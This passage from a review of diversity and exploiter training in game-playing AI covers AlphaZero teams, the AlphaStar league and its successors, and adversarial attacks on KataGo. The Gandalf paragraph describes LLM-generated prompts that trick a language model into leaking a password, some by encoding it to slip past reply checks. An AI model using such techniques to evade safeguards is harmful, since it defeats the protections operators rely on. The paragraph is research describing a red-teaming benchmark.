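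However, removing the walls made forts harder to build as well as reducing randomness. Hiders could build a fort from two boxes and a wall, but in the open they needed more boxes. Some of the stages may therefore be missing because building was harder. Keeping the same walls in every episode would have separated the two explanations, but none of these tests did so.

Results from a simpler arena suggest that a suitable layout can replace some of the randomness. The arena had one room in a corner with fixed walls, and only the positions of the room's doors changed. The agents still learned to chase, block the doors, use a ramp to climb in and defend against the ramp. Hiders could not lock ramps in this version, so they pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors.

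Hide-and-seek is therefore strong evidence that competition can create an auto-curriculum, and reasonable evidence that a varied environment helps. It is only indirect evidence that diversity among policies helps, because opponents changed over time but nobody tested whether a varied population would have found box surfing sooner or discovered a seventh stage.

### A diverse team of chess players

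Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested diversity more directly in *Diversifying AI* by comparing AlphaZero with a team of AlphaZero-style players trained to play chess differently from one another. In the main version, ten players shared one neural network, and an extra input specified which player the network should play as. In total, the team played as many training games as the single AlphaZero.

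Player 0 trained only to win. The other nine also received a diversity reward at each position:

(1 − (d/ℓ)³) × φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ lists where the pieces are and the castling rights. ψᵢ is the average of φ over player i's games, and ψⱼ is the same average for the most similar teammate. If player i has its king on a certain square more often than that teammate, positions with the king there earn a bonus. The distance between the two averages is d, and ℓ is the distance the researchers want. The bonus falls to zero when d reaches ℓ and becomes a penalty beyond it, so players have no incentive to keep diverging at the expense of playing well.

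The players developed different habits, such as when they castled and which pawns they advanced. But across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players together chose an average of only 2.45 different moves per position when they searched as deeply as in training, and 1.65 when they searched for much longer.

To solve a puzzle as a team, every player analysed the position separately. The program then chose one player's move, mostly by comparing how good each player expected its position to be. On five sets of puzzles designed to be difficult for computers, player 0 usually matched or beat AlphaZero. Choosing among players improved results further, but not everywhere:

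| Puzzle set | Extra puzzles solved compared with player 0: smaller team | Main team |
|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.86% | 0.39% |
| Challenge | 2.22% | 0% |
| Penrose | 2.94% | −0.61% |
| Hard Talkchess | 11.06% | 9.16% |
| Lichess | 7.34% | 1.67% |

The smaller team had five players and less training. Its results are averages over three training runs, while the main team had only one.

Having every player analyse the position also takes more computing than using one. The researchers therefore compared the team with player 0 searching the same number of times, using different random choices each time. On the Lichess puzzles, the diverse team did better at every team size and search budget they tried. This is good evidence that different players found solutions that repeated attempts by one player missed.

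In an early abstract, Zahavy and colleagues said that their team of agents solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero. In the abstract of a later version, they replaced that figure with the phrase "superior puzzle-solving abilities".

Changing the starting positions used in training produced much larger gains. A version of AlphaZero with the smaller training budget solved 11.76% of the Challenge puzzles and 3.64% of the Penrose set, which contains positions that computers tend to misjudge. When the researchers let it start self-play games from those positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 76.47% and 96.23%, respectively.

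This result partly reflects training on the test puzzles themselves. But when AlphaZero was trained on some of the Penrose puzzles and tested on others, it still solved 88.24%. Training on variations of one Penrose position and testing on another gave only 11.76%, so the benefit did not extend far. AlphaZero's main difficulty seems to have been that ordinary self-play rarely reached such positions, and the diverse team only partly made up for this.

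### Choosing the right player

The main team played AlphaZero from 74 openings, as both white and black. The researchers repeated every game with 500 random seeds.

| Who played for the team | Win rate | Elo lead over AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| The best player for each opening, chosen with hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

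About 30 points of the 50-point lead therefore came from player 0 alone, and 21 from choosing the right player. Player 0 was the strongest overall but not the best in any single opening, as expected if the other players had learned niche skills.

Zahavy and colleagues chose players for games very differently from how they chose them for puzzles. For each game, they picked a player mainly by comparing every player's results against AlphaZero in the other 499 repetitions of the same opening. This is a fair way to show that the players specialised, but not that the team could recognise the right specialist in an opening it had never played or against an unfamiliar opponent.

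Player 0's lead is harder to explain. Player 0 had no diversity reward, but its network also learned from the other players' games, and it may have faced more varied opponents. The main team was trained only once, so some of the lead could also be luck in training, which repeating the matches 500 times cannot rule out.

More elaborate ways of pairing players for training games did not substantially improve on self-play or PSRO. The researchers suggest that chess may be too transitive to benefit, meaning that it has too few cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This fits poorly with Sanjaya and colleagues' view that strong chess programs need large, diverse populations. It need not conflict with the puzzle results, because players can be useful for solving different positions even if there are no important cycles in who beats whom.

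### Asking language models for new strategies

Random changes to a program usually break it, so recent searches use language models to propose new strategies as working code. Dharna and colleagues compared four versions of this approach. One tried only to improve the current strategy, one searched only for novel strategies, and a third combined the two. The fourth, a baseline, repeatedly prompted the model for new strategies without giving it the results of earlier ones.

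In the combined version, a language model proposes an "interestingly new" strategy and judges whether it really differs from similar stored ones, so the method doesn't need a grid of predefined behaviours. The program keeps the strategy if it differs. If not, the strategy must beat its nearest neighbour to replace it.

The first test of these methods was Car Tag, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile opponent. The novelty-only search found many kinds of strategy but few good ones. The improvement-only search and the baseline found good strategies but less variety. The combined search had the highest average score for variety and quality together.

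That score divides the strategies into 625 cells, averages the best performance in each, and counts empty cells as zero, so it rewards variety. When the researchers compared only the best strategies from each method, the differences were not statistically significant. One explanation they offer is that language models can already produce many good strategies for this kind of problem.

Their second game, Gandalf, was less familiar. An attacker has to trick a language model into revealing a password, while different defences inspect the request or the reply. The figures are median success rates over four runs:

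| Search | Word filter on replies | AI check on replies | Word filter on requests | AI check on requests | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and improvement | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Improvement only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| No feedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined search did well against each defence separately, but no method beat all four together. Some attacks got past the checks on replies by getting the password in code, such as a number for each letter, but their requests were too obvious to pass the checks on requests. Others got past the checks on requests by hiding their purpose, but then the password appeared openly in the reply. Keeping both kinds of specialised attack did not produce one that combined the two techniques.

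The Core War experiments had a similar problem with specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of them, at least one evolved program won or tied, but a single evolved program did so against only 27.9% on average. The higher figure is for a collection with a specialist trained for each opponent, and a player would still need to know which one to use.

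Training over several rounds against a growing list of earlier winners produced better all-round programs. When tested against 317 human programs, they beat or tied a larger share on average from round to round, and one of the strongest beat 80%. Variety helped the search find good programs, but these were converging on a similar way of playing. Programs from separate runs became somewhat more alike in their results, although their code remained just as varied.

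### Variety that helps and variety that doesn't

A search that keeps hundreds of strategies has to select some of them as opponents. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to do this in three simple games, using a method that improves each side in turn against 50 fixed opponents from the other. They selected opponents that behaved differently, selected them at random, or used one of two methods based on tournament results.

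The most successful method selected opponents that posed different challenges. For each candidate, it ranked the strategies on the other side by how well the candidate did against them, grouped candidates with similar rankings, and took the best from each group. In a cat-and-mouse game like Car Tag, the best cats from this method beat 56.7% of the mice in a final tournament, compared with 42.0% when opponents were selected for differences in behaviour and 39.5% when they were selected at random. All the methods had the same number of test games.

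Choosing opponents for their behaviour was no better than choosing at random in any of the three games. One likely reason is that the program judged behaviour from a single match, where each player's actions depend partly on the other player. A mouse may take an unusual route because the cat chasing it is bad. Wider coverage also did not guarantee good counter-strategies. In a game with two pursuers and two evaders, the random method's evaders covered about as many kinds of challenge as the ranking method's, but were less reliable at producing a strong reply to every opponent. The experiments used small neural networks in toy games, so other kinds of variety might help in more complex games.

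Language models can also narrow their play without getting better. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tic-tac-toe and three variants in which a program can calculate the best moves. Asking the model to reason before moving reduced the variety of its moves in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, it already played almost the same way every time. Reasoning substantially improved its choice of moves only in ordinary tic-tac-toe.

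Some loss of variety is unavoidable as a player improves, because there are fewer good moves than legal ones. Sha and colleagues therefore calculated the highest entropy a player could have in a given position without changing its accuracy:

h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂ (n − k)

Here n is the number of legal moves, k is the number of optimal moves, p is the probability of choosing an optimal move, and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p. With six legal moves and two optimal ones, a player who chooses an optimal move 80% of the time can have an entropy of up to 1.92. A perfect player's entropy can range from 0, if it always chooses the same optimal move, to 1, if it chooses both equally often.

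Training the model to copy one optimal move per position made it more accurate, but its entropy fell early and by more than the gain in accuracy required. Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety, and accuracy stayed competitive when the model also reasoned before moving. The researchers worry that a model with less varied moves will explore less and miss better strategies in later reinforcement learning, but they did not run that training.

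## How the StarCraft II league searched for weaknesses

A skill that no agent discovers can create a systematic weakness, because no agent learns to defend against it. A systematic weakness is a fault that a whole population shares, so its members never lose to each other because of it. If no one in a population of rock-paper-scissors players chooses scissors, always choosing paper looks like perfect play. In StarCraft II, Dark Templars are soldiers that opponents cannot see without special detection. If no agent builds them, detection wastes resources, and training will tend to eliminate it. Every agent is then likely to lose to the first opponent who does build them.

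More games within the same population will not reveal the problem, so DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, trained alongside exploiters, agents that learn to beat particular other agents without having to be strong in general. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the system and test many of its parts separately in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their results are some of the best evidence from a large game for Yang and colleagues' third claim.

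### Learning from human games first

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and each sees only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and suit different strategies.

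Every AlphaStar agent began by imitating people. The researchers trained one network per race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. They also summarised each recording as z, a list of the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything that appeared later in the game. When the network receives a z, it tries to play in that style, and otherwise it chooses its own strategy.

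Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agents for winning. Training also kept them close to human play by penalising all agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, and by often giving main agents a bonus for following a z taken at random from the human games.

### Main agents and exploiters

The league is the population of stored players together with the agents still in training. It had three types of agent:

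| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents (35%), all stored players (50%), and old main agents it can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Current main agents, with some easier earlier versions if it is losing badly | All stored players |
| When the program stores a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After it beats every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
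| What happens next | It keeps training | It starts again from the imitation network | It has a 25% chance of starting again |

Suppose a main agent never prepares for invisible units. A main exploiter starts out playing roughly like a person, so it can already build Dark Templars, which are invisible. It practises against the main agents until it wins most of its games, and the program then adds a frozen copy of it to the league. The main agent keeps playing that copy until it learns to detect invisible units, while the exploiter starts again and may find a different weakness.

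The exploiter can specialise because it doesn't have to defend against any other opponent. Restarting it also makes it less likely to spend the whole run refining one successful attack. League exploiters search more broadly, for strategies that beat every stored player, including old exploiters. They address systematic weaknesses more directly, since a fault in the main agents alone might already be exploited by another player in the league.

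The twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips each. They left behind almost 900 stored players.

### Choosing the next opponent

Fictitious self-play wastes many games on old opponents that the agent nearly always beats. AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponent B with this probability:

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

Here x_B is the agent's current win rate against B, and the sum runs over all candidates. The usual weight is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use x(1 − x), which gives the most weight to opponents of about their own level.

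Suppose there are three candidates and p is 2:

| Agent's win rate | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share with x(1 − x) instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 21% |

The rule matters more in a large league. If an agent beats 99 stored players 90% of the time and loses 90% of its games to one exploiter, choosing opponents uniformly would give that exploiter 1% of the games. With p = 2, the exploiter gets 45%, so the agent trains often against a rare strategy that beats it. Rectified PSRO does the opposite and drops every opponent that beats the learner.

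A weighting rule only makes the main agent work on faults that exploiters have already exposed, so it cannot find a fault that no agent in the league exploits.

### What the exploiters added

The researchers tested parts of the system in a much simpler setting, with Protoss playing Protoss on a single map. Training stopped at 10 billion steps, whereas a main agent in the full run took about 190 billion. They then compared three leagues:

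| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding the first type of exploiter raised the main agent's Elo rating by 153 points, and adding the second raised it by another 131. These gains are hard to convert into win rates because the paper's Elo formula uses e where the usual one uses 10. The total gain of 284 points would mean winning 67% of games under the paper's formula and 84% under the usual one.

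Relative population performance is one league's score against another when both choose their equilibrium mixtures of players. Each league seems to have been scored against a common reference league, because three leagues that played only one another would average 50%. A league's mixture can include exploiters, so adding them can raise its score even if the main agents do not improve. The Elo ratings are therefore better evidence that the exploiters made the main agents stronger.

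Those ratings come from games against 57 test agents. Seventeen followed chosen human strategies, and the other 40 were early main agents and league exploiters from the full run. The complete league may have had an advantage because its main agents had trained against exploiters of the same kind.

Exploiters also need their own training games. Some of the gain from adding them could therefore come from more training overall, unless the smaller leagues received the computing power that the missing exploiters would have used. A league with extra main agents in place of the exploiters would test this and help to show whether the main agents needed opponents that specifically targeted them or just more opponents.

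### What old opponents added

Another comparison used only main agents and changed how they chose opponents. The last column is the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
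| Half prioritised, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

The self-play agent typically lost more than half its games to at least one of its own past versions, which is direct evidence for the worry about repetition. Its Elo rating, only 21 points below the mixture's, would not have revealed this on its own. The test cannot show whether the agent forgot how to beat the old version or whether the two belonged to a real cycle in the game.

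Agents trained only against old opponents could still beat their past versions but were hundreds of points weaker, at least over 10 billion steps. The mixture combined the fast learning of self-play with a better memory, without using a measure of diversity.

In the full league, main agents showed little sign of cycling through the same strategies. At each point in training, the equilibrium mixture of all the stored players consisted mostly of recent ones. The researchers also counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but judging by how often the program stored copies, that would explain a ratio of only about 30 to 1. The exploiters seem to have supplied the cyclic strategies while the main agents kept improving.

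### How much of the variety came from people

Human data made a much bigger difference than exploiters in the simplified tests. Each of the last three rows adds something to the row above:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
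| With strategy summaries, z | 1,540 |

For comparison, the game's built-in "very easy" program scored 418 and its "elite" program scored 603, so the agent with no human data was weaker than the easiest opponent on the list. It might have improved with more training, but after 10 billion steps of play against versions of itself, it still could not play StarCraft at even a basic level.

In an example from Vinyals and colleagues, an agent that fights well with ground units is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use aircraft well. AlphaStar mostly overcame this obstacle by imitating people who already had such niche skills.

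The table also shows that starting from human play was not enough. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation without the penalty, and the penalty added another 380. The penalty may have helped by keeping unusual human strategies in use, or by stopping agents from forgetting how to play competently. The summaries are closer to a test of variety, because they make a main agent practise many different human plans. They added 140 points, about as much as the main exploiters did.

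Testing against these agents probably overstates the value of human data, since they all learned from human games and 17 of them followed human strategies. But this bias can hardly explain a score below that of the "very easy" program.

Most of AlphaStar's useful variety probably came from people. Even the exploiters started from the imitation network, so their attacks began as variations on human play. The exploiters still improved an agent that already had all the human data, so they contributed something that imitation did not. But the experiments did not include a league of exploiters without human data, so they cannot show whether exploiters would find useful strategies on their own.

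Letting an agent act faster may also reduce variety. AlphaStar could take only a limited number of actions per minute. Doubling the limit lowered its Elo from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suggest that a faster agent focuses more on controlling its units precisely and less on learning different strategies.

### Ranked games and held-out strategies

AlphaStar played people on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. The final agents reached these ratings:

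| Race | Rating | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three agents were in Grandmaster, the top division, and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. The agents that had only imitated people had an average rating of 3,699, already above 84% of players. Reinforcement learning therefore took AlphaStar from good amateur play to nearly the top of the rankings.

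AlphaStar had never trained against these opponents, but they also didn't know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". An opponent who meets an agent once has little chance to find a flaw and practise exploiting it. The researchers stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because the accounts were no longer anonymous.

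The researchers also tested the main agents against 17 "validation agents" that followed chosen human strategies. According to the main text, the main agents improved against these opponents, and the graph's axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)". But the caption describes the graph as showing the share of validation agents that beat the main agents, and presents its steady rise as a sign of robustness. A rise in that share would mean the main agents were getting worse, so the caption must have the two sides the wrong way round.

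The validation agents trained separately from the league but used the same methods and human data. Each followed a fixed strategy, and none trained to attack the finished main agents. AlphaStar's wins against them show that it could handle those versions of the strategies, but a person might carry out the same strategies better.

One of the plans was a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets near the opponent's base at the start of the game. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked through AlphaStar's published games and found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten it with uncommon strategies, including this one. They attribute this to poor scouting, meaning that AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing. Testing against held-out opponents can therefore miss a weakness even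 when one of them nominally uses the strategy that exploits it.

### When exploiters stop winning

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters were no longer strong enough to find the remaining faults. Each one had at most 4 billion steps, or about a day, to catch up with an agent that had been improving for weeks.

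Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, made the second criticism and argued that AlphaStar's computing power should have been used elsewhere. At Tencent, they had tried to copy AlphaStar's league with about a thirtieth of the overall training speed. Their version played only Zerg on one map and had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

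The league had all the right types of agent, but the exploiters were too weak to make the main agent change, partly because training time was limited. Giving each exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days before it could start again. With fewer steps, exploiters that returned to the imitation network could hardly catch up with the main agent. The imitation network was also weaker than AlphaStar's.

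Han and colleagues responded by getting more variety from the human games. They trained six extra versions of the imitation network, each on games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Exploiters could start from these specialists. They could also continue from an earlier exploiter that still won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, which gave a promising attack more time to develop.

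In week-long tests, these changes produced stronger main agents and exploiters that used a wider range of units, but the league as a whole improved only slightly. It improved much more when the researchers also added a penalty that kept each agent close to its version from about 12 hours earlier. This penalty steadied learning and was unrelated to opponent diversity.

The final system trained for 57 days on 144 graphics processors and 13,440 processor cores. It won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. That is a strong result for a much smaller system, though the system combined diverse exploiters with hand-written rules, such as which building to make after seeing enemy aircraft. One Grandmaster noticed that it was bad at doing several things at once.

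A varied league does not necessarily produce a varied player. Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar, playing Zerg against human Zerg players, made only four types of unit apart from workers, and used others only against Terran and Protoss. Facing the other races may therefore have produced more variety than the exploiters did in Zerg games, although a player with a narrow style can still be hard to beat.

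### Giving exploiters a strategy to try

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, reached a similar view of AlphaStar's exploiters when they rebuilt its league. As training continued, the exploiters lost their ability to beat the main agent. Their new system, ROA-Star, gave most exploiters a particular human strategy to pursue instead of letting them search freely.

The researchers grouped human games by their opening moves and selected 193 strategy summaries. Whenever an exploiter started again, the program gave it one of three tasks:

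- In 30% of cases, it copied the current main agent and concentrated on one of that agent's most successful strategies. This could expose mistakes in how the agent controlled its units.
- In 50% of cases, it started from the imitation network and practised a strategy that the main agent could not carry out properly. This could expose a gap in the agent's plans.
- In the other 20%, it searched freely, as in AlphaStar.

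Exploiters needed a different reward to learn unfamiliar strategies. With AlphaStar's reward for following a summary, they could collect points by making the common units on the list and skipping the important ones. Huang and colleagues rewarded each correct item only until the first mistake, then used an extra training signal to teach the missing item. On six difficult strategies, exploiters with the old reward never completed the opening. With the new method, exploiters that had made all the earlier items went on to make the last one between 50% and 80% of the time.

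ROA-Star also included a network that predicted hidden parts of the opponent's strategy from what the agent had seen. Agents earned a reward when scouting made the prediction more accurate. The researchers trained versions with different parts for five days and measured each main agent's win rate against the opponent that did best against it:

| Version | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
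| With exploiters given random human strategies | 12% |
| With exploiters given selected strategies | 21% |
| With prediction and scouting only | 19% |
| Full ROA-Star | 50% |

The opponents were the other versions' main agents from those five days, so the comparison doesn't cover every possible strategy, but it suggests that choosing exploiters' strategies carefully works better than choosing them at random. Prediction and scouting helped about as much without changing the exploiters, and combining them with carefully chosen exploiter strategies worked far better than either change alone. This makes sense because an agent that has practised against every strategy in the league can still lose if it cannot tell which one it is facing.

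After ten days, ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any player in either league was 44%, compared with 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. The gap in average win rate was much smaller, at 84.1% to 70.2%. The 1% is weak evidence about the original AlphaStar, because the rebuilt version had much less training and Han and colleagues had already found that the method works badly on a small scale.

ROA-Star used roughly thirteen times fewer resources than AlphaStar by Huang and colleagues' own figures, although they describe the difference as "orders of magnitude". Its main agent took 44 billion steps, about a quarter as many as one of AlphaStar's, and ROA-Star trained four agents instead of twelve. Each agent used slightly more processor cores. But ROA-Star learned only Protoss against Protoss on one map, while AlphaStar learned all three races on four maps.

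### Twenty games against the same agent

The most useful test of ROA-Star addressed the caveat about anonymous games. Three professional Protoss players, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world for that race, each played 20 games against ROA-Star in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays during breaks and were encouraged to try different strategies.

ROA-Star won 32 of 60 games against three well-prepared professionals (10, 12 and 10 wins). It also won three of five games against herO, who ranked second. The 60-game result is impressive, and much better evidence of robustness than 30 games against strangers.

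Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could beat ROA-Star consistently, but the results leave some doubt about this. ROA-Star took an early lead against all three players, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Two of them finished level with ROA-Star, so it must have lost more than half of its games against them after the early lead. Twenty games may have been too few to show how far its win rate would fall.

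A similar pattern appeared in competitive Pokémon. *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports that its best agent won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. The researchers also trained an exploiter against each of their four highest-rated agents, and after 3 million training steps every exploiter won nearly all its games.

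### Leagues since ROA-Star

The computation needed to train a full league has limited its use. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of self-play that AlphaStar's three types of agent greatly increase the computation required. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposed a way to train exploiters with less data, and some later projects have kept only parts of the original design.

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game much simpler than StarCraft II in about 240 million steps. Its league used AlphaStar's rule to sample opponents from a pool of one existing strong agent and the learner's own past versions. Most training games were against scripted programs, and the mixture of opponents changed over five stages. The researchers kept six other programs for testing. Scripted opponents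 are an easy way to add variety if somebody has already written them, but they can only exploit faults that their programmers thought of.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) used a poker league with a different aim, to win more from players who make mistakes. It added hand-made weak players to the league, and a long history of the agent's past versions. An agent that faced only strong opponents would get little practice at exploiting obvious errors.

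More variety did not always help. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of the card game Exploding Kittens, trained agents to copy several teachers before improving them through league self-play. It found that agents with six teachers from the same algorithm ended up beating agents whose six teachers were of different kinds. One agent won the most games overall while another beat the most opponents, because some agents won heavily against weak players and others narrowly beat nearly everyone. For a league that aims to remove weaknesses, the number of opponents beaten matters more, but it depends on which opponents are in the tournament.

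Recent StarCraft projects have used language models instead of large leagues. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes models that play StarCraft II directly. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave models an hour to write a program for the older StarCraft: Brood War. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against three leading programs written by people. How much a model had practised against the seven strongest available programs was the strongest predictor of its score. Those programs were also part of the test, so this does not show that practice prepared models for new opponents.

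Fighting games test more directly which weaknesses a league leaves unfixed. *FightLadder* (2024) used a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar experiments on Street Fighter, in which league training and PSRO both made agents more robust than the single-player model they started from. The researchers then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new attacker until it stopped improving. The attacker learned to beat all of them, and won about 94% of its games against the league's agent.

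## Weaknesses that remained in superhuman Go programs

The attacker that beat the Street Fighter league may have won only because the league's agents were mediocre. Go is a harder test because the best Go programs have become far stronger than any person, mainly through self-play. If great strength removes systematic weaknesses, a newly trained attacker should find little to exploit in these programs.

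### Losing to an opponent on the floor

The idea for the test came from experiments with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used humanoid fighters that had trained for at least 680 million steps against random past versions of their opponents. They froze one fighter, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. This new opponent, called an adversarial policy, is much like one of AlphaStar's exploiters, but trained without a league.

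In one of the games, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. Without this information, the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time but did much worse than before against the ordinary one. A limp blocker won less than 1% of games, so the adversarial blocker had confused the runner with the particular postures it had found, not just by being unfamiliar.

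Training the runner further against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner up. They suggested using a population that keeps adding new agents "to promote diversity". The original victims had already trained against stored opponents, so training against old versions alone had not removed the weakness. However, these robots were clumsy, and a stronger player might not have such an obvious fault.

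### An attacker for KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the same approach on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network estimates how promising each move is and which player will win. The program searches possible continuations before choosing a move. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

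The attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker started with a random network and played against early versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions with more search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

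They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a very different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attack goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It fills the last empty points beside the ring and captures the whole group, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

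KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game, it had until move 189 to do so, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Yet KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that the estimate can stay this high for many moves after the ring can no longer be saved.

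The attacker searched 600 visits per move, however much KataGo searched:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, its exploitability at that level is at least about 0.95, nearly as bad as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

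More search helped, but 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker also learned to set its traps further ahead. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of an earlier attacker's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before it in the final attacker's wins at 10 million visits. When given 1 billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

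Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest on a public Go server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the method to beat several more programs. The fault is therefore fairly general, and exploiting it doesn't require a precise sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

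### Beating the champion and losing to beginners

The attacker is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on the public server and ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice on the research team also beat it.

The attacker can still beat KataGo because its whole strategy relies on its opponent making one mistake. It gives up most of the board while it prepares the ring, and in the analysed game KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90% before the tenth move. Against KataGo, the capture more than makes up for this loss. A beginner who notices that the ring is in trouble can save it, and then has an enormous lead.

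The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. This is a non-transitive cycle, like rock-paper-scissors, and it includes one of the strongest Go players in the world. An Elo rating based on games against people would have given the attacker almost no chance against KataGo.

Wang and colleagues present the cycle as a problem for the spinning-top hypothesis, which holds that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. It is a problem for anyone who uses the hypothesis to conclude that superhuman programs are safe from cycles. But KataGo could be better than every human and still be far from perfect play, so Go may still become more transitive at a level that no program has reached.

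Self-play plausibly explains the fault. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, the opponent has little reason to attack it and the owner never learns to defend it. Such groups are also very rare in normal games, according to David Wu, KataGo's developer. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the fault.

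### Three attempted repairs

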